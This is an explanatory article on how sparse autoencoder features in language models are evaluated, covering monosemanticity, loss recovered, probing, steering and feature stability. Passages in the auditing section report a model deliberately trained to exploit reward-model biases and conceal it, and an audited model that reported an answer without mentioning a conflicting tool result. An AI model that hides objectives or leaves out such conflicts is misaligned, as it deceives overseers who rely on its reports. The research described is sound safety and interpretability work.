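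The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for monosemanticity because automated interpretability and probing depend only on which inputs a feature fires on, and the encoder determines that. With a frozen decoder, the feature directions are random, but the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire.

The frozen encoder did clearly worse than the trained one. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5, while fully trained features averaged 0.90. Its probing accuracy of 0.64 is about the same as the 0.65 that *SAEBench* reports for individual coordinates of the residual stream in the same layer. The 30% is still a useful warning that a fair number of random detectors have a pattern that a language model can describe.

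### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained one, with an interpretability score of 0.88 for BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its directions can't match meaningful features except by chance. In 2,304 dimensions, the probability that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 random starting directions is less than 10⁻³¹⁵.

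The calculation rules out a close match, but a direction can be useful without one. If a direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its start, the part at right angles to the start can have length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Suppose the start is r, and the network has an underlying feature with direction t. In so many dimensions r and t are almost certainly close to perpendicular, so the direction can become

d = 0.8r + 0.6t

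which has a cosine of about 0.6 with t. Two unrelated directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder has no restriction at all, so it can learn to detect t as well as any ordinary encoder. The feature could therefore be perfectly monosemantic, and using it in an edit would still move the activation vector a long way along t.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The last row below is for a fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start. The frozen decoder in the previous table isn't completely random, because it starts from directions that match the spread of real activations.

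| Minimum cosine with the start | Longest learned part | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The editing score falls only slightly as the limit rises to 0.95, then drops sharply when the directions can't move at all. Most of the editing performance seems to come from a small learned part of the directions. This supports Korznikov and colleagues' point that a good editing score doesn't require accurate directions, but it doesn't support the stronger reading that random directions do as well as learned ones.

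Fully trained autoencoders also usually did better than the restricted versions across the three layers. Out of 30 comparisons on each measure, they were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. With only three training runs of each version, some of the remaining differences could be real but too small to detect.

### Which inferences fail

The random-network controls show that a high average automated score doesn't establish that the network learned the features. This weakens part of the original comparison with neurons, because the features could have outscored neurons on the activation test without any learned structure.

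The evidence for the Arabic-script feature doesn't have this weakness. The feature fires on many different tokens, and a network that gives each token an unrelated random vector would not be expected to represent them alike. The feature also makes further Arabic tokens more likely, and this effect depends on output weights that shuffling would scramble. A network with trained token vectors and random weights elsewhere would be a harder test, because those vectors could already group Arabic tokens together.

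None of the controls shows that features from trained models are polysemantic. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three restricted versions on the same data and compare each measure separately, over several runs if possible. For monosemanticity, it would also help to compare trained and random networks using features with similar token entropy, so that the result doesn't just reflect how many single-token features each network has.

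## Tests that do not depend on reading features

Comparing a trained dictionary with a random one still requires a person or a language model to read features, but two other kinds of test do not. Researchers can put an autoencoder's reconstruction back into the language model and measure how much worse its predictions get, or they can use the features for a task with a known right answer, such as classifying texts. What these tests imply about monosemanticity is less clear, because a dictionary can be complete or useful without being monosemantic.

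### Loss recovered

The ablations of single features showed that particular features affect predictions. To test a whole dictionary at once, Bricken and colleagues replaced the transformer's MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, ran the rest of the model, and measured the loss. They compared the damage with that from setting all the activations to zero:

loss recovered = (zero-ablation loss − loss with SAE) / (zero-ablation loss − original loss)

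The score is 100% if the reconstruction does no damage and 0% if it does as much damage as removing the MLP activations. A/1, with 4,096 features, scored 79%. A/5, with 32 times as many features (131,072), scored 94.5%.

Bricken and colleagues advise taking these numbers "with a significant grain of salt". They expect a long tail of features, so that each further reduction in the loss takes more features than the last. If so, 79% of the loss could correspond to much less than 79% of the underlying features.

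A high score is also no evidence that the features are monosemantic. The neurons, treated as a dictionary, would recover 100% because they reproduce the activations exactly, while a dictionary containing only perfectly monosemantic features for Arabic and DNA would recover almost nothing. But the score does show a limit on what the features can explain, since someone who understood every feature in A/1 still couldn't explain the remaining 21%.

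Bricken and colleagues suggested a stricter test, in which a language model predicts each feature's activation from its description and the predictions replace the real activations. This would measure how much of what the layer does is captured by the descriptions. They estimated that simulating 100,000 features on one 4,096-token passage would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices.

### What the zero baseline hides

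Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 5.0 with the MLP activations set to zero and to 3.42 with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Another possible baseline is to replace every activation vector with the average one. Suppose that gives a loss of 3.8. Then the same autoencoder gets two very different scores:

- zero baseline: (5.0 − 3.42) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 79%
- mean baseline: (3.8 − 3.42) / (3.8 − 3.0) = 47.5%

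The mean baseline is arguably fairer, because an autoencoder can output the average vector through its bias b without using any features. In this example, outputting only that vector would recover 60% of the loss when measured against the zero baseline. The losses here are invented, so the actual corrected figure for A/1 could be higher or lower than 47.5%.

Bricken and colleagues say in an appendix that the percentage is an overestimate, because a model with its MLP ablated may be an especially bad baseline. They add that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP can reach similarly high percentages, although they don't show the data. If a few neurons can provide most of the layer's benefit, A/1 could recover 79% by capturing that benefit while missing most of what makes the full layer better than a small one.

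*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a LessWrong post, raises concerns about doing interpretability with only 79% of the loss recovered and recommends aiming above 90% because the zero baseline is so weak. Most of the detailed evidence in *Towards Monosemanticity* comes from A/1, the dictionary that recovered 79%.

### The gap as lost training compute

The zero baseline is even weaker when the autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream of a deep model, because zeroing the stream halfway through destroys nearly everything the model has computed. Some interpretability researchers therefore prefer to express the increase in loss as lost training compute, by estimating how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model with the autoencoder inserted.

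Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rising to 2.3 with the autoencoder and to 13 with the residual stream set to zero. The loss recovered is 10.7/11, or 97%. But if training such a model to a loss of 2.0 takes ten times as much compute as training it to 2.3, the model with the autoencoder is only as good as one trained with 10% of the compute. Loss recovered doesn't reflect this because it is linear in the loss, while each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

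By one rough estimate, most autoencoders reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with 1% to 10% of its compute, or less. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4, with 16 million features, had the best result at the time, about 10%. These figures are for one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a computation through several layers could add more error.

Other researchers accepted the criticism of the zero baseline but were less pessimistic about autoencoders. One reply was that converting loss to compute is difficult because it requires a reliable curve relating the two for the model being studied. Another was that an autoencoder could still be useful despite a large loss of compute, so researchers should judge it by what it helps them do. A third was to treat explainability as a separate measure of quality, alongside reconstruction.

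Separating the two measures makes sense for monosemanticity. A large gap means that the dictionary misses much of the model's activity, which may or may not be polysemantic. The features may still be poor when the gap is small, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data.

### Probes on 113 datasets

A probe predicts a label, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, from a model's activations. If a few learned features correspond closely to the label, a probe that uses only those features should need fewer examples and be less likely to rely on irrelevant patterns.

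Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features with classifiers trained on raw activations, using the language model Gemma-2-9B and 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. For each dataset, they found the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two labels, and trained a logistic regression on them. For the raw activations, they used five standard methods, from ordinary logistic regression to small neural networks.

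"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" compared probing methods on 113 datasets. For each dataset, it selected the method that did best on validation data, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. It then compared the selected methods on separate test data, so the test results could not influence the selection. An autoencoder probe was selected on 14 of the datasets, but including autoencoder probes slightly lowered average test performance.

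Autoencoder probes also failed to help in conditions meant to favour them:

| Condition | Range tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few training examples | 2 to 1,024 examples | no average improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive | no average improvement |
| Wrong labels | up to half the labels flipped | no average improvement |
| Changed inputs | 8 datasets, for example with the text in another language | often worse than logistic regression |

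The last result is partly due to how the features were chosen. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The eight features selected for it included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the eight by relevance, using their descriptions. A probe with only the top-ranked feature did better on the changed inputs than one with all eight. The living-room feature may well be monosemantic, but the selection rule also picked irrelevant features for the probe.

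Probes also worked better with less sparse dictionaries, in which more features are active per token. But researchers at Google DeepMind, studying a chat version of the same model, found that for most autoencoder designs, less sparse dictionaries had less interpretable features when the researchers weighted features by how often they fired. A change that improves probing can therefore make features harder to interpret, which is a good reason not to measure monosemanticity by probing accuracy.

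The probing team had hoped autoencoders would do better. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how they repeatedly found a promising result for autoencoders, then saw the advantage disappear when they looked harder for a strong baseline.

### Detecting harmful requests

The Google DeepMind team had worked extensively on autoencoders and wanted to know whether they helped with a practical safety task. In results published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect requests with harmful intent. They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that the probes had not seen.

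The datasets also included harmless requests that looked harmful. For example, the task might be to count the words in a quoted dangerous request.

- An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new examples.
- The best single feature could not fit even the training data well.
- About 20 features together fitted the training data and similar test data, but did distinctly worse on the new examples.
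- Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on the new examples than probes trained on the original activations. This suggests that the reconstruction loses some information relevant to harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental autoencoder research a lower priority. They stress that this result alone would not have justified the decision, and they also cite failures on other tasks and problems such as absorption and low sensitivity. They still found autoencoders useful for checking data. One feature that separated the two training sets well seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this before the main comparison, and the fix probably helped the linear probes too.

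Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed about what the experiment tests. He thinks it tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't really a claim about autoencoders. He expects that even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into understandable features with nothing missing, a probe using a few of those features might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe.

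The word-counting prompts show how he could be right. A dictionary could have perfectly monosemantic features for weapons, fraud and violence but none for harmful intent. A request to count the words in a bomb recipe would then activate the weapons feature, and a probe that relied on that feature would give a false alarm. The probe would fail because the features represent different concepts from the label. Smith and colleagues accept that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept. If it does, the autoencoder failed to learn it, which would be a real fault in the dictionary's coverage but not in the monosemanticity of its features.

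A win would not have proved that the features were monosemantic either, because a classifier can combine many polysemantic units so that their unrelated responses cancel out. The winning method used the coordinates of the residual stream, which few researchers would call monosemantic.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. In the best-known success, in 2024, Anthropic amplified the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations and to describe itself as the bridge. This is much stronger evidence of a causal effect than the Arabic text from the one-layer model, because Claude 3 Sonnet is a commercial model with many layers.

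Steering is weak evidence of monosemanticity, however, because it uses a feature's direction, while the encoder determines which texts the feature fires on. If the bridge feature is mostly active on unrelated text, as the critic quoted earlier argues, a feature can steer as its name suggests and still fire on many other things. Even the direction doesn't have to be accurate, as Korznikov and colleagues' editing test showed.

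A demonstration with one feature also doesn't show that autoencoders are a good way to steer a model. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared steering methods by using each one to work a given concept into a model's responses to ordinary instructions, with another language model scoring the results. Autoencoder features did worse than several simple baselines, including asking for the concept in the prompt.

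That result now looks less damaging. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to choose and label the features, and came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. So at least part of the original failure came from picking the wrong features or mislabelling them, and a low steering score can reflect the labels more than the features. They also found that, in contrast to earlier work, high sparsity may not be necessary for successful steering. Their method relies on supervision, though, which removes some of the appeal of a dictionary learned without labels.

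### Audits of a model with a hidden objective

Auditing is closer to how researchers hope to use features, because the auditor doesn't know in advance which concept to look for. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic built a test case by training a version of Claude to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on made-up documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

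AI agents could uncover the objective with the help of a sparse autoencoder, but only if the autoencoder's training data included the made-up documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating text. Marks, who led work on the test case, says that ordinary semantic search turned out to be a good baseline. The audit still succeeded, but the result is less impressive for autoencoders than it first seemed.

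*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the exercise with an autoencoder trained only on generic text. The autoencoder did not reliably improve the agents' success rate, whichever other tools they had. The agents found features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward-model bias. Such a chocolate feature could be perfectly monosemantic and still not reveal why the model keeps adding chocolate.

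### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with a new method that has no dictionary, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other reconstructs the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the trained autoencoders explain 60–80% of the variance.

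Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the root cause of the test model's behaviour without access to any of that model's training data. The comparison with the sparse autoencoder is somewhat uneven, though, because the natural language autoencoder started from the weights of the test model, which had already been trained on the made-up documents, while the sparse autoencoder learned its features from generic text.

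Monosemanticity doesn't apply to this method in the usual sense, because a description isn't a fixed unit that fires on some inputs and not others. But the method has a similar problem, because its descriptions can be false. As training improved the reconstructions, the descriptions became more informative on tests with known answers, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes more than details, and claims that recur over several tokens more than isolated ones.

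Anthropic uses the new method alongside learned features. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The written descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. To check this, the researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each learned feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result.

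This is good evidence about what happened in that conversation, even if the features aren't monosemantic. If the "ends in 91" features also fired on song lyrics, the explanation would still hold, because the conversation contained no lyrics.

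## Whether the learned features are the model's own units

A learned feature can respond to exactly one thing and still be a product of the method. For example, the sparsity penalty created the earlier feature for red squares. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. However, they thought universality favoured the first view, since dictionary learning found many of the same features in two different transformers.

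### The same features in two transformers

Transformers A and B differ only in their random starting weights, and their dictionaries learned from activations on different tokens. To compare features, the team ran both transformers on the same 41 million tokens and correlated the features' activations. They then matched each feature in A/1 with the most correlated feature in B/1.

The Arabic-script feature has a correlation of 0.91 with its counterpart in the other transformer, and the Hebrew, DNA and base64 features have counterparts too. The median correlation is 0.72 across all A/1 features, compared with 0.46 for the two transformers' neurons. So learned features recur much more reliably than neurons, although a correlation of 0.72 means the typical counterpart accounts for only about half of the variation in a feature's activations (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

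Features with similar activations usually help to predict the same tokens, even when the correlation between their logit weights is low. The logit weights of the two Arabic features have a correlation of 0.23. Another pair of features fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One in citations. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation between their logit weights is negative. Both features strongly favour the full stop that comes next, and their small weights for all the other tokens look like noise. Bricken and colleagues therefore multiplied each activation by the logit weight of the token that actually followed, and found that features with similar activations usually had similar products.

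### From recurrence to reality

The argument that these features are real units of the network goes roughly like this:

1. Two separately trained networks yield many of the same learned features.
2. An accident of one training run would not appear in both.
3. Nothing else that the networks have in common explains the match.
4. Therefore the features are units that both networks use.

The match is good for two small transformers and a dictionary of 4,096 features, but later studies with larger dictionaries and stricter criteria found much less agreement.

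Similar features in two transformers are unlikely to be accidents, but they may not be the models' own units. Both transformers learned from the same text, and a pattern in that text could produce similar activations in any network trained on it. Both dictionaries also come from the same method, so if the sparsity penalty creates a feature for red squares in one network, it will probably do so in the other.

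Even if the features come from something both networks learned, they might not be its basic units. A recurring feature could combine several narrower features, or be an arbitrary part of something continuous. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes reveals this problem.

### How base64 splits

The 512-feature dictionary has a single base64 feature. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three, which together cover the same strings. One is for letters, one is for digits, and one is for strings that encode ASCII text (ordinary characters). The 16,384-feature dictionary, A/2, has many more base64 features. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

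The distinction between letters and digits probably comes from how the model divides text into tokens. Two digits in a row, such as "89", become a single token, so the token after a single digit can't start with another digit. The digit feature gives digits much lower logit weights than the letter feature does.

The ASCII feature responded particularly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, and this was the clue to what the feature represented. When the team decoded the strings that activated each feature most strongly, they found ASCII text in this feature's examples but in none of the examples for the other two.

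These splits follow real differences between strings, so they aren't arbitrary, but they don't show whether the network has one base64 feature, three or dozens. Some features split in larger dictionaries while others merge, so a larger dictionary isn't simply a finer division of a smaller one.

### Hundreds of features for "the"

Bricken and colleagues unexpectedly found hundreds of features for "the", each for a different kind of text. Having one feature for each word and one for each subject would seem more natural. With 100 common words and 50 subjects, that would take 150 features, while a separate feature for every combination would take 5,000.

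Features for combinations, such as "the" in physics text, may come from the L1 penalty, as with red squares. But the team thinks the transformer itself probably represents some combinations. If it had only separate features for "the" and for physics, their effects on the next token would add up, raising the probability of everything that tends to follow "the" and everything that occurs in physics text. A feature for the combination lets the model more sharply predict tokens that fit both, such as "Lagrangian".

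*Towards Monosemanticity* explains feature splitting by conjecturing that there is an ideal set of features, which dictionary learning would find with a large enough dictionary. Many of these features would form clusters with similar directions, because they have similar effects on the model's output. A small dictionary covers each cluster with one broad feature, and a larger one represents the cluster's features separately. On this account, dictionaries of different sizes describe the same features at different levels of detail, and a small dictionary is still a useful summary.

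Another possibility is that some features form continuous families, or manifolds. There may then be no unique way to describe a family with a finite list of directions, and no correct number of features. Splitting could continue for as long as the dictionary grows, whereas it should eventually stop if an ideal set of features exists.

### Changing only the random seed

Comparing two transformers mixes differences between the networks with differences between the dictionaries. To remove differences between the networks, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the autoencoder's starting weights.

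The Hungarian algorithm paired every feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other to maximize their total similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Two dictionaries of 32,768 features each for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,072 features each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

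Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on the detection test. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to something unrelated. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable features that another run finds.

Paulo and Belrose found that the features learned from different seeds overlapped less in larger dictionaries, and more with the older ReLU and L1 design that Bricken and colleagues used than with TopK. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared between seeds. These results are consistent with the higher agreement between A/1 and B/1.

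High agreement between runs isn't enough to show that features are real, though. Principal component analysis gives essentially the same directions every time it runs on the same data, but few researchers would call those directions the network's units.

### Unstable features in stable subspaces

A feature found by one autoencoder but not by a second might be noise, or the second might represent the same activity differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues investigated this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), using 96 TopK autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a feature with a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did.

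About half of the features were stable and a tenth were unstable. Other designs gave different results on the same layer:

| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.7% |

The unstable features mattered little individually. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features fire less often. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

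As a group, however, the unstable features had a reproducible structure. Their directions were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable features, and the subspace that contained them in one run also fit the unstable features from other runs well. The autoencoders seemed to learn roughly the same subspace but represent it with different axes.

If some of the activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle, an autoencoder could describe them using three directions 120 degrees apart. Rotating all three by 60 degrees would give exactly the same average error and sparsity, so the random seed determines which set it learns. But each rotated direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest original, so all three would count as different features under the usual cut-off of 0.7.

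Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether sharing a subspace can make features unstable, using artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions of their own, and 20 shared a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Sharing a subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does so in GPT-2, where the unstable features span several hundred dimensions rather than two.

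When autoencoders were trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, nearly all the features' stability disappeared, even though some features still got high automated scores. The text and the method were the same as before, so this is good evidence that they alone don't explain why features recur, and that stability depends on something GPT-2 learned in training.

### How much training data the autoencoder sees

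In an October study, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference version trained on 500 million. The table gives the percentage of features in Gemma-2-2B that matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

| Design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
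| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |

The reconstructions were already very close to the reference at 25 million. So two dictionaries can preserve the model's predictions almost equally well while sharing fewer than half of their features. Features without a strict match could differ a lot in meaning. In one pair with moderate similarity, the first feature responded to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

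The percentages may even be too optimistic, because the two runs probably started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had been different.

More data helps, but it can't guarantee agreement. Ghosh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the smaller and larger runs converge on the same features as the data grows. The crucial condition is identifiability, which means that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features. The three directions on a circle violate it, because every rotation is equally good no matter how much data there is.

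### Why a parent feature develops gaps

Absorption, which stopped the "starts with S" feature from firing on "short", can recur in every run. Chanin and colleagues traced this fault to hierarchies, in which a child feature never occurs without its parent.

Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1, where p represents the parent feature, "starts with S", and c represents the child feature, the word "short". The autoencoder can learn p and c as separate features, or it can keep p for the parent and use (p + c)/√2, which also has length 1, for the child.

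| Text | Strengths with separate features | L1 cost | Strengths with a merged child | L1 cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another word with S (p) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| "short" (p + c) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and √2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every word exactly, but the merged one has a lower penalty. The merged dictionary requires the parent feature to stay off on "short". The encoder row p − c can do this, since it gives a weighted sum of 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". The resulting feature looks like "starts with S" but has an exception that nothing in the concept explains.

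The red-square example needed an extra learned feature because red and square also occur separately. Here the child never occurs alone, so two learned features are enough. In Chanin and colleagues' simulation, the parent was present in 25% of examples and the child in 5%. At those rates, merging lowers the average penalty from 0.30 to about 0.27.

Training can also get there gradually. Suppose the child's direction is proportional to c + δp, where δ rises from 0 to 1. When both underlying features are present, the parent feature only has to supply the remaining 1 − δ, and the total cost is

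(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The cost is 2 when δ = 0, about 1.62 when δ = 0.5, and 1.41 when δ = 1. It keeps falling as δ increases, so gradient descent never has to pass through a worse solution. Chanin and colleagues proved the same result for a version without the length limit, in which the cost falls from 2 to 1.

Absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent feature still fired on the combination, but at a strength of about 0.67 instead of 1. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

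Absorption is a serious problem for the argument from recurrence. "Short" starts with S in any collection of text, and the sparsity penalty is the same for any seed, so two runs could easily develop the same gap. Making a dictionary sparser tends to increase absorption, and Paulo and Belrose found that it also increases agreement between seeds, so features can become more reproducible while becoming less accurate.

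### The case against canonical units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define an ideal, or canonical, set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be broken down further). Differences between seeds already count against uniqueness, so Leask and colleagues concentrated on the other two properties.

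One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to add features to it from a larger dictionary trained on the same model. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature must contain information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it gets worse, the smaller dictionary now represents the same thing twice. In a test on GPT-2 with dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding these features usually improved the reconstruction.

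This shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, but a larger one could still be complete. The result is also consistent with the idea that there is an ideal set of features, and that larger dictionaries capture more of it.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first one, which had 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" used about four of its 2,304 features to rebuild each direction. It broke down the direction for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

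The parts are clearly meaningful, but that doesn't show that the network builds "Einstein" out of them. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and some of the rest could be specific to Einstein. Bricken and colleagues' explanation for clusters also applies. Text about Einstein and text about other scientists make many of the same words more likely, so the two directions would overlap even if each were a basic unit.

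### Features that are not single directions

Some units may not be directions. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Engels and colleagues examined a cluster of GPT-2 features that respond to the days of the week. The vectors these features reconstruct form a cycle.

If a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, each day's position takes two numbers, and neither means much by itself. A dictionary could still have one direction for each day, and each of those features would be monosemantic. But the list of seven features would not show the order of the days, which the circle represents. For something continuous, such as colour, even the number of features would depend on the size of the dictionary.

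### The reply from atomic features

This variation could still be compatible with a fixed set of underlying features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions, called atoms, from a much larger set of M. If the atoms occur in enough different combinations, any dictionary with fewer than M directions that still describes every vector exactly must use at least 2K directions for some vectors.

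They give an example of why combinations are a poor substitute for atoms. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree" for both. But to describe a tree somewhere else, they would need a second word that means removing the sidewalk. They would then have as many words as if they had started with "tree" and "sidewalk", but their descriptions would be longer.

A real dictionary is smaller than M and doesn't reconstruct the vectors exactly. Peng and colleagues proved that it will still contain the most common atoms, provided that it allows the right number of active features and the atoms don't always occur together. An atom is certain to be included if it is common enough compared with all the atoms for which there is no room. This leads to three predictions:

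1. Many features in a small dictionary also appear in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different data share the features that are common in both.
3. A large enough dictionary contains both parent and child features.

They tested these predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, for use in tasks such as search. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features.

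About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero, so similarities between the collections don't fully explain the overlap between dictionaries.

To test the third prediction, the researchers used hierarchies with known answers, such as the first one or two letters of a word. The next table shows how often the best feature for "starts with a" fired on words with four different beginnings.

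| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general feature split into separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" in the medium-sized dictionary and reappeared in the largest. Peng and colleagues call the learned features in the middle row "molecules" because each combines the parent with a child. They think many polysemantic features are molecules too. One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary had separate features for these.

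The recovery may have come mainly from a higher limit on active features rather than from dictionary size. The largest dictionary could use 128 active features per text, while the 2,048-feature dictionary could use only 32. When the smaller dictionaries could also use 128, the dip disappeared. So this kind of splitting may result mostly from too strict a limit.

The theory can also reconcile the two main findings about recurrence. A larger dictionary can contain more reproducible features even if they make up a smaller percentage of it. About 14,000 of 32,768 features (42%) recur in Pythia-160M, compared with about 39,000 of 131,072 (30%) in Llama 3 8B. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it is consistent with every run finding the common atoms and runs differing in which rare ones they find.

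Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms in simulations than the mathematical guarantee covers, and they expect that a stronger theorem is possible. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size.

More basically, the proof excludes the hardest cases because it requires every small group of atoms to be far from linearly dependent. Three directions in the same plane are always dependent, so the proof does not cover the artificial features that shared a plane or the days on a circle. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary atoms can produce a curved shape if their strengths vary together, and they found small sets of features that trace out dates and colours. This shows that a dictionary can describe a curve, but not that the features it uses are the only natural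 choice.

The theory also conflicts with the account of absorption, partly because of how strengths vary. Peng and colleagues assume that a child can be stronger than its parent. Suppose the child has strength 1 and the parent 0.5. A merged feature that supplies the child at strength 1 would also supply the parent at strength 1, and the autoencoder can't subtract the excess because strengths are never negative. Exact reconstruction then requires separate features. But in one of Chanin and colleagues' simulations, the parent's strength varied slightly and absorption still occurred, because the reduction in the penalty outweighed the small reconstruction error.

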